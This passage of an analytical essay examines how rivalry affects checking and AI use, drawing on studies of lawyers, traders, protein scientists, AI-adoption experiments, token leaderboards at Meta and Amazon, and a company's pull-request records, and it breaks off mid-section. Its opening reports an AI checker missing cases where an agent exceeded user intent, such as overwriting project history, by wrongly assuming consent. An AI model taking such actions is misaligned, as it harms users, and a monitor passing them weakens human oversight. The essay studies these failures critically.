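An AI checker can repeat an agent's mistake. In Anthropic's early tests, a Claude model used as a checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. An agent that does so has presumably misread the request in the same way. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the checker so that they can't influence its decision, but that doesn't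 help if both misread the request.

Some of those 52 actions were in the test because an Anthropic employee had rejected them. So people working on their own projects do catch things that a checker would let through, even though the paid testers rarely did. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but they will get little practice at reviewing if they leave everything else to the checker.

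## Races for speed in law, finance and science

Lawyers, traders and scientists competed on hours and speed long before they had AI agents, and economists have measured some of the results. Studies show rivals in law pushing one another into working too much, and rivals in finance spending heavily on speed that benefits almost nobody else. The claim about AI agents depends on races making the work itself worse, and only the science studies offer good evidence of that.

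### Law firms and long hours

Junior lawyers at large American law firms, called associates, work for a salary for several years before the firm either makes them partners or asks them to leave. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996) surveyed associates and partners at two such firms on the East Coast for *Rat Race Redux*. Rebitzer and Taylor reported in a later review that most associates wanted shorter hours at correspondingly lower pay, but that their willingness to work shorter hours depended on the hours other associates worked.

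That condition is the evidence for a rat race, because an associate who simply disliked the hours would want to cut them whatever anyone else did. Associates may have had other reasons for it, such as not wanting to leave colleagues with extra work, but the answers about promotion make rivalry more likely.

Bleakley (1997), in *Observations*, reports that the partners said they cared most about the quality of an associate's work and next about willingness to work hard. But no partner knows every associate's work well, and groups within the firm campaign for their favourites, so partners fall back on hours as an objective measure. About a third of them considered hours a very important indicator of quality. Associates, however, saw hours as the most important factor in promotion. People may therefore pursue a crude measure harder than their superiors intend, which could also happen with a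 leaderboard of token use.

In Landers and colleagues' model, law firms accept long hours because partners share the firm's income equally, so each is tempted to let the others do the work. Partners therefore want to promote people who like working long hours, and the best way to find them is to see who works long hours for years. As on Akerlof's assembly line, a firm that shortened its hours alone would attract the people it least wants.

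Other surveys also found that many people would like to work less, but they are weaker evidence of a race. In an unscientific online poll for ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, 84% of associates said they would take less pay for a lower requirement for billable hours (hours charged to clients). The poll did not measure how their answers depended on their colleagues' hours. In a study of 104 people described by Newswise, only about a quarter said they would work the same hours whatever others did. If others worked 30 hours a week, the average respondent would work 41. But these were hypothetical choices, and people may match one another's hours without competing for anything.

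In *Agglomeration and Hours Worked*, Rosenthal and Strange (2006) used data on actual hours worked from the 1990 US census. Male lawyers in their thirties averaged 50.3 hours a week in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, and 48.3 in three smaller cities nearby. There was little difference for lawyers in their forties. Across professional occupations, they then estimated how hours changed with the number of rivals, meaning people who worked nearby, were of similar age and, in one version, earned a similar wage. Professionals with more rivals worked shorter hours where getting ahead brought no financial reward, but longer hours as the reward rose, especially if they were young. In the largest cities, rivals added the equivalent of at least a standard working week to a young professional's year.

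This is better evidence than the difference between cities alone, because people who like hard work would do it whatever the prize. But ambitious people may still move to the places where the prizes are largest, so the estimate could partly reflect their ambition.

None of these studies measured whether the lawyers' work got worse. Tired lawyers probably make more mistakes, and Kovvali and Masur (2025), in *Labor, Leisure, and Law*, cite evidence that fatigue causes accidents. But an associate who reads a contract a third time also adds to her hours, so competition over hours can reward checking, even too much of it. Ruth is judged on finished tasks, and reading adds nothing to her count. The evidence from law supports the idea that people will give up something they value to keep their place. Lawyers give up leisure, while people on Ruth's team might give up leisure, checking or both.

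### Traders who pay for milliseconds

High-frequency traders use computers to profit from price differences that last a fraction of a second. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York that track the same index of large American companies. When the price moves in one city, whoever reaches the other city first can trade at the old price. Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7.

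The opportunities became shorter, but the typical profit per unit traded stayed about the same. The number of opportunities rose and fell with the market's volatility, without a downward trend. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one pair of products was worth about $75 million a year to the traders who won. To compete for such profits, Spread Networks spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York. The cable cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

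Suppose five equally fast firms compete for the $75 million, so that each can expect $15 million a year. If one becomes a millisecond faster, it can take nearly all of the money until the others catch up. Each firm is therefore willing to pay up to $15 million a year to keep up. If all five pay that much, they are equally fast again and have spent the whole prize on equipment. In Lazear and Rosen's model, this is a contest with almost no luck, so a tiny lead decides the winner.

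Ordinary investors pay for this race in Budish and colleagues' model. Firms that offer to buy and sell shares know that faster traders will sometimes trade against their out-of-date prices, so they charge everyone a little more. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) later measured such races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using messages from the London Stock Exchange. The races accounted for about a fifth of trading in the largest British shares and cost about 0.005% of the value traded. That is tiny for any one trade, but Aquilina and colleagues estimated that it would come to about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

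The comparison between high-speed trading and AI agents fails in two ways. First, the public gains almost nothing when a price adjusts a few milliseconds sooner, but customers may benefit a lot from software that arrives a month sooner. Second, the traders' race wasted money on speed but did not necessarily make anyone careless. A firm whose program trades at the wrong price usually loses its own money within seconds, so it has good reason to test the program.

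On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had written new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was opening that morning. A technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers, and nobody else reviewed the installation. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, and that function was still on the eighth server. When customers' orders arrived, that server began sending out trades without registering that the orders had already been filled.

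The server sent more than four million orders into the market while trying to fill 212. People at Knight were watching, but they first had to work out what was happening. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which turned on the old function there too. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

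Knight is a good example of automated actions happening too fast for the people responsible to control. It lost about $10 million a minute, so even a quick diagnosis would have been expensive. But the case is poor evidence that competition weakens checking. According to the order, Knight had no written rule requiring a second person to review the installation, but the order does not show that competition caused the omission. Knight also bore most of the loss itself, so it did not simply leave others to pay for its errors. The technician and the managers who hadn't required a second review bore only a small part, though, which is closer to Daniel's situation.

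### Scientists who publish too soon

Scientists often compete to publish a discovery first. Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017), in *Researcher's Dilemma*, model two researchers who each have a breakthrough at some point, without the other knowing. An idea improves as its author works on it, but whoever publishes first gets the credit, so each researcher has to decide how long to wait before publishing.

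A simplified version shows how much difference a rival can make. Suppose an idea starts with a quality of zero and each month makes up about 8% of its remaining distance to 100. A researcher values rewards about 2% less for each month she has to wait. If she has a rival, there is also a constant risk of about 8% a month that he publishes first and takes all the credit. (In the full model the risk depends on what the rival decides, but the trade-off is the same.)

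| Situation | Months before publishing | Quality when published |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 20 | 81 |
| A rival | 7 | 45 |
| A rival, and AI makes her ideas mature twice as fast | 6 | 63 |
| A rival, and AI doubles the monthly risk that he publishes first | 5 | 32 |
| Both effects of AI | 4 | 48 |

Competition from the rival lowers the idea's quality by almost half. AI can partly make up for this loss if it mainly helps people develop ideas, or make it worse if it mainly helps rivals reach the same ideas sooner. If it does both equally, papers come out much faster and are about as good as before. Bobtcheff and colleagues likewise find contrasting effects on quality when researchers get better at discovering ideas and when they get better at developing them. A tool that speeds up research therefore needn't lower its quality, even in a race.

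*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) tests whether races lower the quality of research in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They typically fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein, then spend months building a model of its shape and refining it against the data. They deposit the result in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive is unusually helpful for this question because it records when they collected their data, when they deposited the structure and how good the structure is.

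The measures of quality here include how fine a detail the data reveal, how well the model predicts data that the scientists held back while building it, and how many parts of the model have an implausible shape. None of these depends on a referee's taste. A scientist can usually improve at least some of them by spending longer on the work, so skipping the last rounds of refinement is quite similar to skipping a review of an agent's code.

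Measuring competition is harder because teams may avoid difficult proteins, which also produce worse structures. Hill and Stein instead estimated each protein's importance in advance, using what people already knew about it to predict how many citations its structure would receive. They then counted how many teams deposited structures of the same or a very similar protein within a short time. Proteins whose structures were predicted to receive more citations attracted more teams. Scientists also deposited these structures sooner after collecting the data, and the structures were of lower quality.

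Hill and Stein checked whether important structures were worse just because the proteins were harder to work on. They looked at structural genomics groups, which receive public money to solve large numbers of structures and have less to gain from publishing first. The relationship between potential and quality was much weaker in these groups, whereas it would have been just as strong if difficulty explained everything. The groups may differ from university laboratories in other ways, but this is close to the comparison one would want for Ruth and Daniel, because the work and the measure of quality are similar and the reward for finishing first is smaller.

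Publishing these measures didn't stop people from rushing. A scientist who deposits a rough structure first still gets most of the credit. Records of defects in agents' work would likewise do little to prevent rushing unless they affected promotions.

Other teams often repaired the damage later by producing better structures of the same proteins. So the harm was partly temporary, but the repairs used time and money that could have gone to other proteins. Companies may find this kind of repair more expensive, since rough structures in an archive don't stop anyone else's work, while a bug in a payment system can cost customers money before anyone fixes it.

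This can happen even when the race isn't winner-take-all. In *Scooped!*, another study of the same archive, Hill and Stein found that teams who lost a race were only slightly less likely to publish, received about a fifth fewer citations than the winners, and saw modest effects on their careers. The scientists they surveyed thought the penalty was much larger, so fear of losing may have rushed people more than the actual gap justified.

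Ruth and Daniel's contest differs from these races because Ruth can still finish her own tasks after Daniel has finished his, so she loses rank gradually. A scientist loses much of the credit for a protein's structure as soon as a rival publishes it. Hill and Stein's result therefore applies more directly to people or firms trying to launch the same thing first than to colleagues whose manager counts their output.

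Competition can also make scientists check their work more. Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, cites research on the five leading economics journals, where submissions nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s and the acceptance rate fell from about 15% to 6%. Over the same period, papers nearly tripled in length and journals demanded far more revision, including extra tests of whether the results held up. Some of that checking may have had little value, but the example shows that tougher competition can lead to more checking when the people who decide who succeeds require it first.

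### More papers with AI

The most direct evidence on AI and scientific output comes from *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, and used the wording of their abstracts to estimate which researchers had begun writing with AI. After adopting it, researchers posted about 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Some of the largest gains were among people likely to have had trouble writing in English.

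Some of this is good. A chemist who thinks clearly but writes English slowly can now publish more of what she knows. But while more complex prose went with a higher chance of later publication in a journal or conference among papers written without AI, it went with a lower chance among papers written with AI. Editors can no longer treat sophisticated writing as a rough sign of care.

The study doesn't show that AI made any particular researcher less careful. Researchers may adopt AI when they have several results to write up, and weaker papers may now reach the archives because writing them has become easier. The data end in 2024, when researchers mostly used AI to help with writing and could not yet hand a whole analysis to an agent.

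Other studies disagree about quality. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *Can GenAI Improve Academic Performance?*, compared social and behavioural scientists who adopted AI with similar ones who did not. The adopters published more, and in journals with slightly higher impact. If they were rushing, one would expect lower impact. But a journal's impact is a weak measure of whether a paper is right, because it depends on how often other people cite the journal.

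In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) counted papers that used a large American health survey to link one disease to one factor, ignoring the many others likely to matter. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. When they corrected 28 of the reported links with depression for the number of links that researchers had tried, only 13 held up. Checking failed here, but AI is only a possible cause, because companies that sell ready-made papers to authors could have produced many of them with or without it.

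*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers a much longer period, with 41 million papers and several generations of AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but research that used AI covered a narrower range of topics. The difference in output can't be the effect of AI alone, because scientists in large, well-funded laboratories are more likely to use it. The narrower range of topics suggests one way AI could intensify races, by drawing more people to the same problems.

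These studies measure output, style, journals and topics, but mostly not rivalry. Linking their findings to competition would require comparing AI's effect on the work of researchers who have many rivals with its effect on those who have few, a comparison like the one Hill and Stein made with proteins.

### When the number of places is fixed

Wang presents a theoretical model of how AI affects competition for places on leading doctoral programmes in economics and related fields. Applicants often first spend a couple of years as low-paid research assistants, hoping for a strong recommendation from the professor they work for. In the model, the number of places is fixed, and admissions committees see the recommendations but not the assistants' ability.

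Suppose 400 assistants with strong recommendations compete for 100 places, so each has a 25% chance. If AI then helps everyone produce more research and 800 assistants earn strong recommendations, each has a 12.5% chance. No professor would want their assistant to be the only one without AI, even though its use by everyone halves the value of a strong recommendation. Wang concludes that the contest uses up at least part of the gain from AI, and that assistants may end up no better off.

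The model also covers what Wang calls "effort laundering", in which an assistant uses AI to produce polished work with little thought. Suppose half of all assistants are able and hard-working. Without AI, 90% of them produce clean code, compared with 30% of the rest, so clean code raises the chance that its author is able and hard-working from 50% to 75%. If AI lets 95% of both groups produce clean code, the chance stays at 50% and the professor learns nothing from it. Wang expects professors to rely more on work that AI can't do for an assistant, such as proposing an original hypothesis, although the amount of such work left keeps changing.

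The paper offers a theory without data, and one step seems wrong. Wang says that when a recommendation becomes less valuable, the assistant's wage must stay the same or fall, or the work must become easier, for the job to remain acceptable. But by the paper's own equation, a lower chance of admission means the wage must rise if the work stays as hard. The paper also refers to an idea "at the heart of the user's query", which looks like a leftover from a chatbot's answer. If so, some of the work was delegated to a chatbot and not checked closely enough. The basic point about fixed places doesn't depend on either passage, and Wang proposes a fair way to test it, by checking whether successful applicants now need more research to their names while the share of assistants admitted stays the same.

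### A conference with twice as many papers

Theoretical computer science may be seeing something similar. In November 2026, the public list of submissions to the 2027 edition of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, showed 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 submissions for each of the previous two editions. The programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

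If each paper needs three reviews, the number of reviews needed has risen from about 2,400 to about 5,000. The number of qualified reviewers can hardly have doubled in a year, so each must review more papers, spend less time on each or rely more on AI. The whole field now has the same kind of overloaded queue as Ruth's team. If the conference accepts a fixed number of papers, the average chance of acceptance has also halved, as in Wang's model. The list alone doesn't show whether the additional papers are worse or whether rivalry produced them. Even a theorist with no rivals would probably write more papers if each took less time.

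The committee has adopted several experimental rules:

- No author may submit more than five papers.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names.
- Each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

Under the limit of five, a researcher who could produce twelve papers with AI gains nothing at this conference from a sixth, so she might as well spend the time improving the other five. The limit doesn't affect someone with two papers, and total submissions still doubled while it was in place. Because submissions are public, careless work can damage the author's reputation even if the committee rejects the paper, so the person responsible bears some of the consequences.

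The video requirement is the most interesting rule because it tests the author's understanding instead of the polish of the text. But an author can memorize a script, perhaps one that an AI wrote, and answers to live questions would be harder to fake. A clear explanation also doesn't prove that every step of a proof is right. A machine-checked proof would often be better evidence of that than a person's confidence.

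A conference can limit what people submit to it, but not how many papers they write to advance their careers. A group of theory faculty has therefore asked hiring committees to consider at most three items of each candidate's work from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier work, and to test how well the candidate understands those items. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, describes the proposal in *How Will We Judge?* (2026).

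Under this proposal, a fourth recent paper would help a candidate only if it was better than one of the other three, so she would have more reason to spend a spare month checking a proof than starting another. The July start date could favour candidates with many older papers, since the limit does not apply to those. If two people are working on the same theorem, the first to post a proof will probably still get most of the credit, however few papers a hiring committee reads.

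## How rivalry changes people's use of AI

The lawyers, traders and protein scientists who raced their rivals mostly did so without AI. Researchers have only begun to test whether people use AI differently because their rivals use it. The experiments suggest that people want AI more when others have it, and that they take more risks after a rival takes more. None measures how carefully people check an agent's work when they are competing.

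### Parents who don't want their children to fall behind

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked roughly 2,000 parents how much they would pay for a three-month premium Claude subscription, worth $60, that their teenager could use for schoolwork without restrictions. Each parent named four prices, for situations in which 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI.

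To give the answers real consequences, the researchers picked one parent in a hundred and drew a random sum of money. If the parent's price was higher than the sum, the parent got the subscription. Otherwise, the parent got the money. Parents do best under this rule by stating their true price. If the sum drawn is $30, for example, a parent who values the subscription at $25 but says $40 gets the subscription instead of the $30.

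Among the 993 American parents in the main experiment, the average price rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers using AI (95% confidence interval $1.67 to $2.00). An increase from 20% to 80% raised the price by about $11, or more than 60%. Parents who answer four such questions in a row may guess that their prices are supposed to go up, so a longer version of the study, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* (2026), adds a test in which 186 parents each saw only one situation. They offered an average of $17.98 if 20% of teenagers used AI and $26.02 if 80% did, a smaller but still substantial rise of 45%.

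About half the parents in the main experiment also read a warning about a field experiment. In that experiment, high school students who had used OpenAI's GPT for a semester scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when they later had to work without it. On average, parents who read the warning went from believing that AI improves students' skills to believing that it harms those skills. Yet they offered only 36 cents less for the subscription than the other parents (confidence interval from $2.55 less to $1.83 more). Of those who read the warning, 57% preferred that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

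One would expect this in a rat race. A parent can think every child would be better off without AI and still buy it, because going without is worst for a child whose classmates have it. Ruth would be in the same position if she thought agents were making her a worse programmer but still ran as many as Daniel did.

Warnings can have some effect. In a later experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues added a summary of a policy report that concluded that, on the current path, the risks of AI in education may outweigh the benefits. This time the average price fell, but it still rose strongly with the number of other teenagers using AI.

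### Social pressure or a sign of quality

Parents might also pay more for a popular product because they assume it must be good, as people do when they choose a busy restaurant. Competition would then explain little of their willingness to pay. If this assumption were the main reason, parents who learned that AI was popular would think better of it and be less keen to ban it.

In an experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues told 674 parents that either 40% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. Both figures were true of some sample of earlier respondents. Seeing the higher figure had no clear effect on parents' views. Those who saw it rated Claude 0.18 points better on a ten-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.19 worse to 0.55 better. Their support for a ban was 2.8 percentage points lower, with an interval from 10 points lower to 4.5 higher. In a smaller test, 200 parents were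 asked to imagine that either 20% or 80% of teenagers used AI, and there was again no clear difference in support for a ban.

The 2026 paper concludes that these tests rule out learning about quality as the driver, which seems too strong. The higher figure raised parents' own estimates of AI use by only 15 percentage points, while the situations they priced differed by as much as 60. If the effect on perceived quality grows in proportion, the data are consistent with a 60-point difference raising Claude's rating by about two points out of ten. This experiment also didn't ask parents for a price. Some of the $11 may therefore reflect a belief that popular products are better, although nothing in the results suggests that this belief accounts for most of the amount.

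The parents' explanations are more direct evidence of rivalry. Bursztyn and colleagues asked 458 parents why they let their child use AI even though they would prefer that no student could use it. The most common reason, which 20% gave, was that the child would otherwise fall behind. About 13% said they restricted or supervised the child's use, and 11% said they had no control over it.

Those last two answers are the study's closest evidence about supervision. The price measures whether parents want their child to have the tool, and a parent who pays $26 may check the homework as carefully as one who pays $18. So the study is good evidence that rivalry can increase delegation, at least to a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether rivalry reduces checking.

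### A race with a safe option

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gave people an explicit choice between speed and safety. Each participant played a company racing one other to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose either a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which also earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of money, and tied players split the prize.

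Players who made unsafe moves risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings. Only players who won or tied could suffer this setback, and its probability was their share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. In the 90% group, for example, a winner who had played unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that people's general appetite for risk, which they measured in a separate task, would be related to how often they played unsafe. Neither prediction held up. They then added the group with a maximum of 10%, where unsafe moves were more common than in the other two groups by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper gives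 the opposite direction, but the statistics and the discussion agree on this one.)

The size of the prize may help explain why the difference between a 60% and a 90% maximum mattered so little. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who also plays safe every round ties and earns 59 units in total. A single unsafe move wins the whole prize and, with a 90% maximum, carries only a 10% risk, so the player can expect about 99 units. With a 60% maximum, the expected total is about 103. But the maximum should have mattered more to people in the experiment because they played unsafe far more than once.

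After these disappointing results, Fernández Domingos and Han searched 2,888 decisions by 338 people for patterns they hadn't predicted. The coefficients below are changes in log-odds, and the last column shows them as probabilities.

| What changes | Coefficient (standard error) | 95% interval | Chance of an unsafe move, if otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe, full model | 0.607 (0.192) | 0.23 to 0.98 | 65% |
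| Rival's last move was unsafe, with a separate baseline for each pair | 0.282 (0.148) | −0.01 to 0.57 | 57% |
| Player is one step further ahead, full model | −0.296 (0.149) | −0.59 to −0.004 | 43% |
| Player is one step further ahead, ignoring first-round moves | −0.238 (0.150) | −0.53 to 0.06 | 44% |
| Player is one step further ahead, simpler model | 0.065 (0.067) | −0.07 to 0.20 | 52% |

All figures except those in the last row apply to players whose own last move was safe. In the two fuller models, the figures for being ahead apply only when the rival's last move was also safe.

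People were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had done so. The estimate in the second row is less than half as large, perhaps because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout the game, which can look like copying. The estimate is still positive, and this pattern is the more convincing of the two.

Despite the paper's title, the evidence that falling behind leads players to play unsafe is weak. The effect is barely significant in the full model, not significant if the model ignores first-round moves, and reversed in the simpler model. Even in the full model, it reverses after a player's own unsafe move. Where the effect does appear, fear may not explain it. Only players who win or tie can suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up can play unsafe without risking one and earn more in every round.

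Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations don't isolate cause and effect, because each player's choices depend on everything that has happened in the game so far. They also point out that everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show whether people would have played more safely alone. The experiment does suggest that carelessness can spread, so that if Ruth sees Daniel skip his reading without consequences, she becomes more likely to skip hers. The game may understate the problem in an office, because each player's setbacks hurt only that player, while Daniel's bugs can also harm Ruth.

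### The experiment that seems to be missing

No published experiment appears to have compared people paid by rank with people paid for their individual results on how much they rely on an AI or how carefully they check its output. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because the claim that rivalry changes people's use of AI depends on that comparison.

Older contest experiments without AI give some reason to expect rivalry to affect how people use AI. Fernández Domingos and Han cite several in which people took more risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all or when they had little chance of winning. But the results vary with the rules and the competitors, and gambling on a lottery differs somewhat from using AI-written code without reading it.

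Individual pay has not had a consistent effect on reliance either. The bonuses that Holstein and colleagues offered for solving images without the AI's help made people accept fewer of its suggestions, including good ones. On images where the AI was more accurate than people, acceptance fell from 73% to 30%, or to 52% when the bonus was offered only on images where the AI was unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by contrast, a bonus for accurate ratings did not reduce over-reliance on AI assistance, and assisted raters were not significantly more accurate overall.

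*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes a study in which evaluators ranked online workers who hoped for a contract extension. The evaluators could also learn how much some of the workers had relied on AI. This design can show how people behave when someone is watching their use of AI, but not what happens when pay starts to depend on rank. The study also complicates the claim that competition increases AI use, because a person who wants to impress an evaluator may prefer to seem less dependent on AI. At some technology companies in 2026, people who wanted to impress evaluators preferred to seem more dependent on it.

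### Competing to use the most tokens

Employees began running up their use of AI to look productive, a habit known in the industry as "tokenmaxxing". The best-known case is Claudeonomics, a leaderboard that an employee built at Meta. Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that it showed the top 250 users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". In 30 days, Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens. The top user accounted for about 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average for the company's 85,000 or so employees. At $5 per million tokens, that would have cost more than $1.4 million.

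Some employees left agents working for hours to increase their totals. A developer told The Pragmatic Engineer that people near the top were producing throwaway work, and that this was obvious from their prompts.

It is unclear whether a high rank on the leaderboard earned anyone money. In January, Meta had changed its performance reviews to offer the best performers bonuses of 200% or more, and it had already told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. There is no evidence that leaderboard rank counted towards those bonuses, though employees may have suspected that it did. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had publicly praised an engineer who spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and, Bosworth said, became five to ten times more productive as a result.

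Amazon had a similar ranking, Kirorank, which scored staff on their activity in Kiro, the company's AI tool for developers. heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that Amazon also had a target for 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Employees could create agents with another internal tool, MeshClaw, and connect them to workplace software. Some told reporters that colleagues were using MeshClaw to automate unnecessary tasks, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). Roytburg (2026) writes in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that it wasn't clear high use earned people at Amazon much more than "brownie points".

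Other people were more worried about coming last, like the Microsoft engineer who inflated their AI use so that it wouldn't look too low. That fear may have had some basis. Fortune (2026) reported in July that 26 Meta employees were suing the company over its decision to lay off about 8,000 people. They allege that Meta chose whom to dismiss using AI systems that drew on data including dashboards of token use. Meta says the claims "lack merit", according to Fox Business' *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that a federal court refused to block the layoffs immediately but could still do so after seeing more evidence.

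If the allegation is true, Meta was in effect punishing low ranks. In the ten-programmer example, a penalty for last place encouraged care because careless work could put someone last. A penalty for low token use doesn't encourage care, because the easiest way to avoid it is to start another agent, whether or not anyone reads its output.

Most of these accounts come from unnamed employees at a few large technology companies, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. The behaviour can't be typical of work in general, because more than half of the American workers surveyed by Lazer and colleagues didn't use AI for their jobs even once a month.

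### What the token contests show about checking

Claudeonomics is striking evidence that people respond to rank, perhaps even when the only certain prize is a title. But it rewarded an input rather than results. Someone who sets an agent to summarise the same document all night wastes electricity and money. This isn't over-delegation as defined here, because a person who bore all the costs wouldn't run the agent at all, let alone check its summaries.

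A contest over who uses the most tokens could even lead to more checking of useful work, since automated checkers use tokens too. An employee who has three models review every change will rise in the ranking faster than one who has none. If the ranking counted finished tasks instead, employees would fall behind by spending time reading the AI's work.

The best hint that real work suffered is one anecdote in The Pragmatic Engineer. A developer said that some serious incidents at Meta seemed to come from careless use of AI to write code, and that the person responsible for one of them seemed to care more about producing a lot of code than about its quality. This fits the claim about competition, but it is one developer's impression of a colleague's motives, and Meta presumably had incidents before it had a leaderboard.

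People can use AI pointlessly even when they aren't competing. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical device company that required about 5,000 employees to send an internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Employees didn't have to outdo each other, but their totals still clustered at the threshold, and 31% of queries were repeated or had nothing to do with work. Similar behavior at a company with a leaderboard may therefore not be due to rivalry.

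The company later revised its incentives and lowered the target to 100. It did this in some branches before others, which let Gong and colleagues estimate the effect. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the decline. The change in useful queries was small and not statistically significant, so the higher target had apparently not been building good habits.

Monthly sales per salesperson also rose by 7%, a surprisingly large increase. Someone who had been sending 200 queries a month would now send about 60 fewer, which would save only an hour if each junk query took a minute. Perhaps each junk query distracted people for longer than that, or the company's other incentive changes helped. Either way, pressure to use AI can do harm even if it doesn't change how carefully people check.

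### How companies responded

Claudeonomics, the leaderboard at Meta, went offline two days after The Information, a technology news site, reported on it. In a message, its creators blamed people who had shared its data outside the company. Meta told Fortune that it had not asked the employee behind it to take it down, but The Pragmatic Engineer says that Meta abolished it after a backlash on social media. In none of these accounts did the leaderboard close because someone decided that the contest was making people work badly.

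Amazon's response looks more like a deliberate correction. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff there were "good intentions" behind the ranking, according to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. The company called it a test version and "not a formal or approved tool" in a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Amazon bins an internal AI leaderboard for its Kiro employees*. New guidelines told engineers that using AI was not a goal in itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*.

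By the end of July, other employers were also reconsidering their incentives as the costs of AI became a burden, according to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026). But in November, Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quoted a Washington Post report that some workplaces still required employees to use a set number of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms.

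These reversals are evidence that companies will stop some harmful contests. But token use is unusually easy to correct, because the company pays for the tokens, gets the bill promptly and can see who used them. A missed bug may harm someone else, surface late and be hard to trace to anyone. An employer that quickly notices a $1.4 million token bill might still take a long time to notice that its staff have stopped reading code.

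Some of the proposed replacements for token leaderboards could make that problem more likely. Scott Wu, who runs Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, says companies got "carried away" with the leaderboards and should measure employees' output instead (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*). Amazon has moved in this direction with "normalised deployments", a metric that heise online describes as measuring how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code.

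Ranking people by what they deploy instead of by tokens should stop them from having agents summarise documents all night. But Ruth and Daniel's manager already measures output, which is why they are tempted to stop reading. Ranking by deployment could weaken checking more than ranking by tokens did, unless bugs that surface later count against people.

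## What records of agent use show about checking

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using the company's unusually detailed records of how people reviewed the work. The company, which the paper doesn't name, sells customer-support software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed them a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month within a year. The company paid for coding agents and put no limit on their use.

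### A company that doubled its output

In the first four months of 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026, ten months after the email, the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

The email seems to have done little, since output barely changed when it went out. To estimate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI tools with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase came for everyone at once in early 2026, and we can't tell from the data how much of it AI caused. AI therefore multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

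The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make the crudest ways of gaming the target unlikely, but they don't measure how useful the extra code was.

Reviewing changed a lot over the same period:

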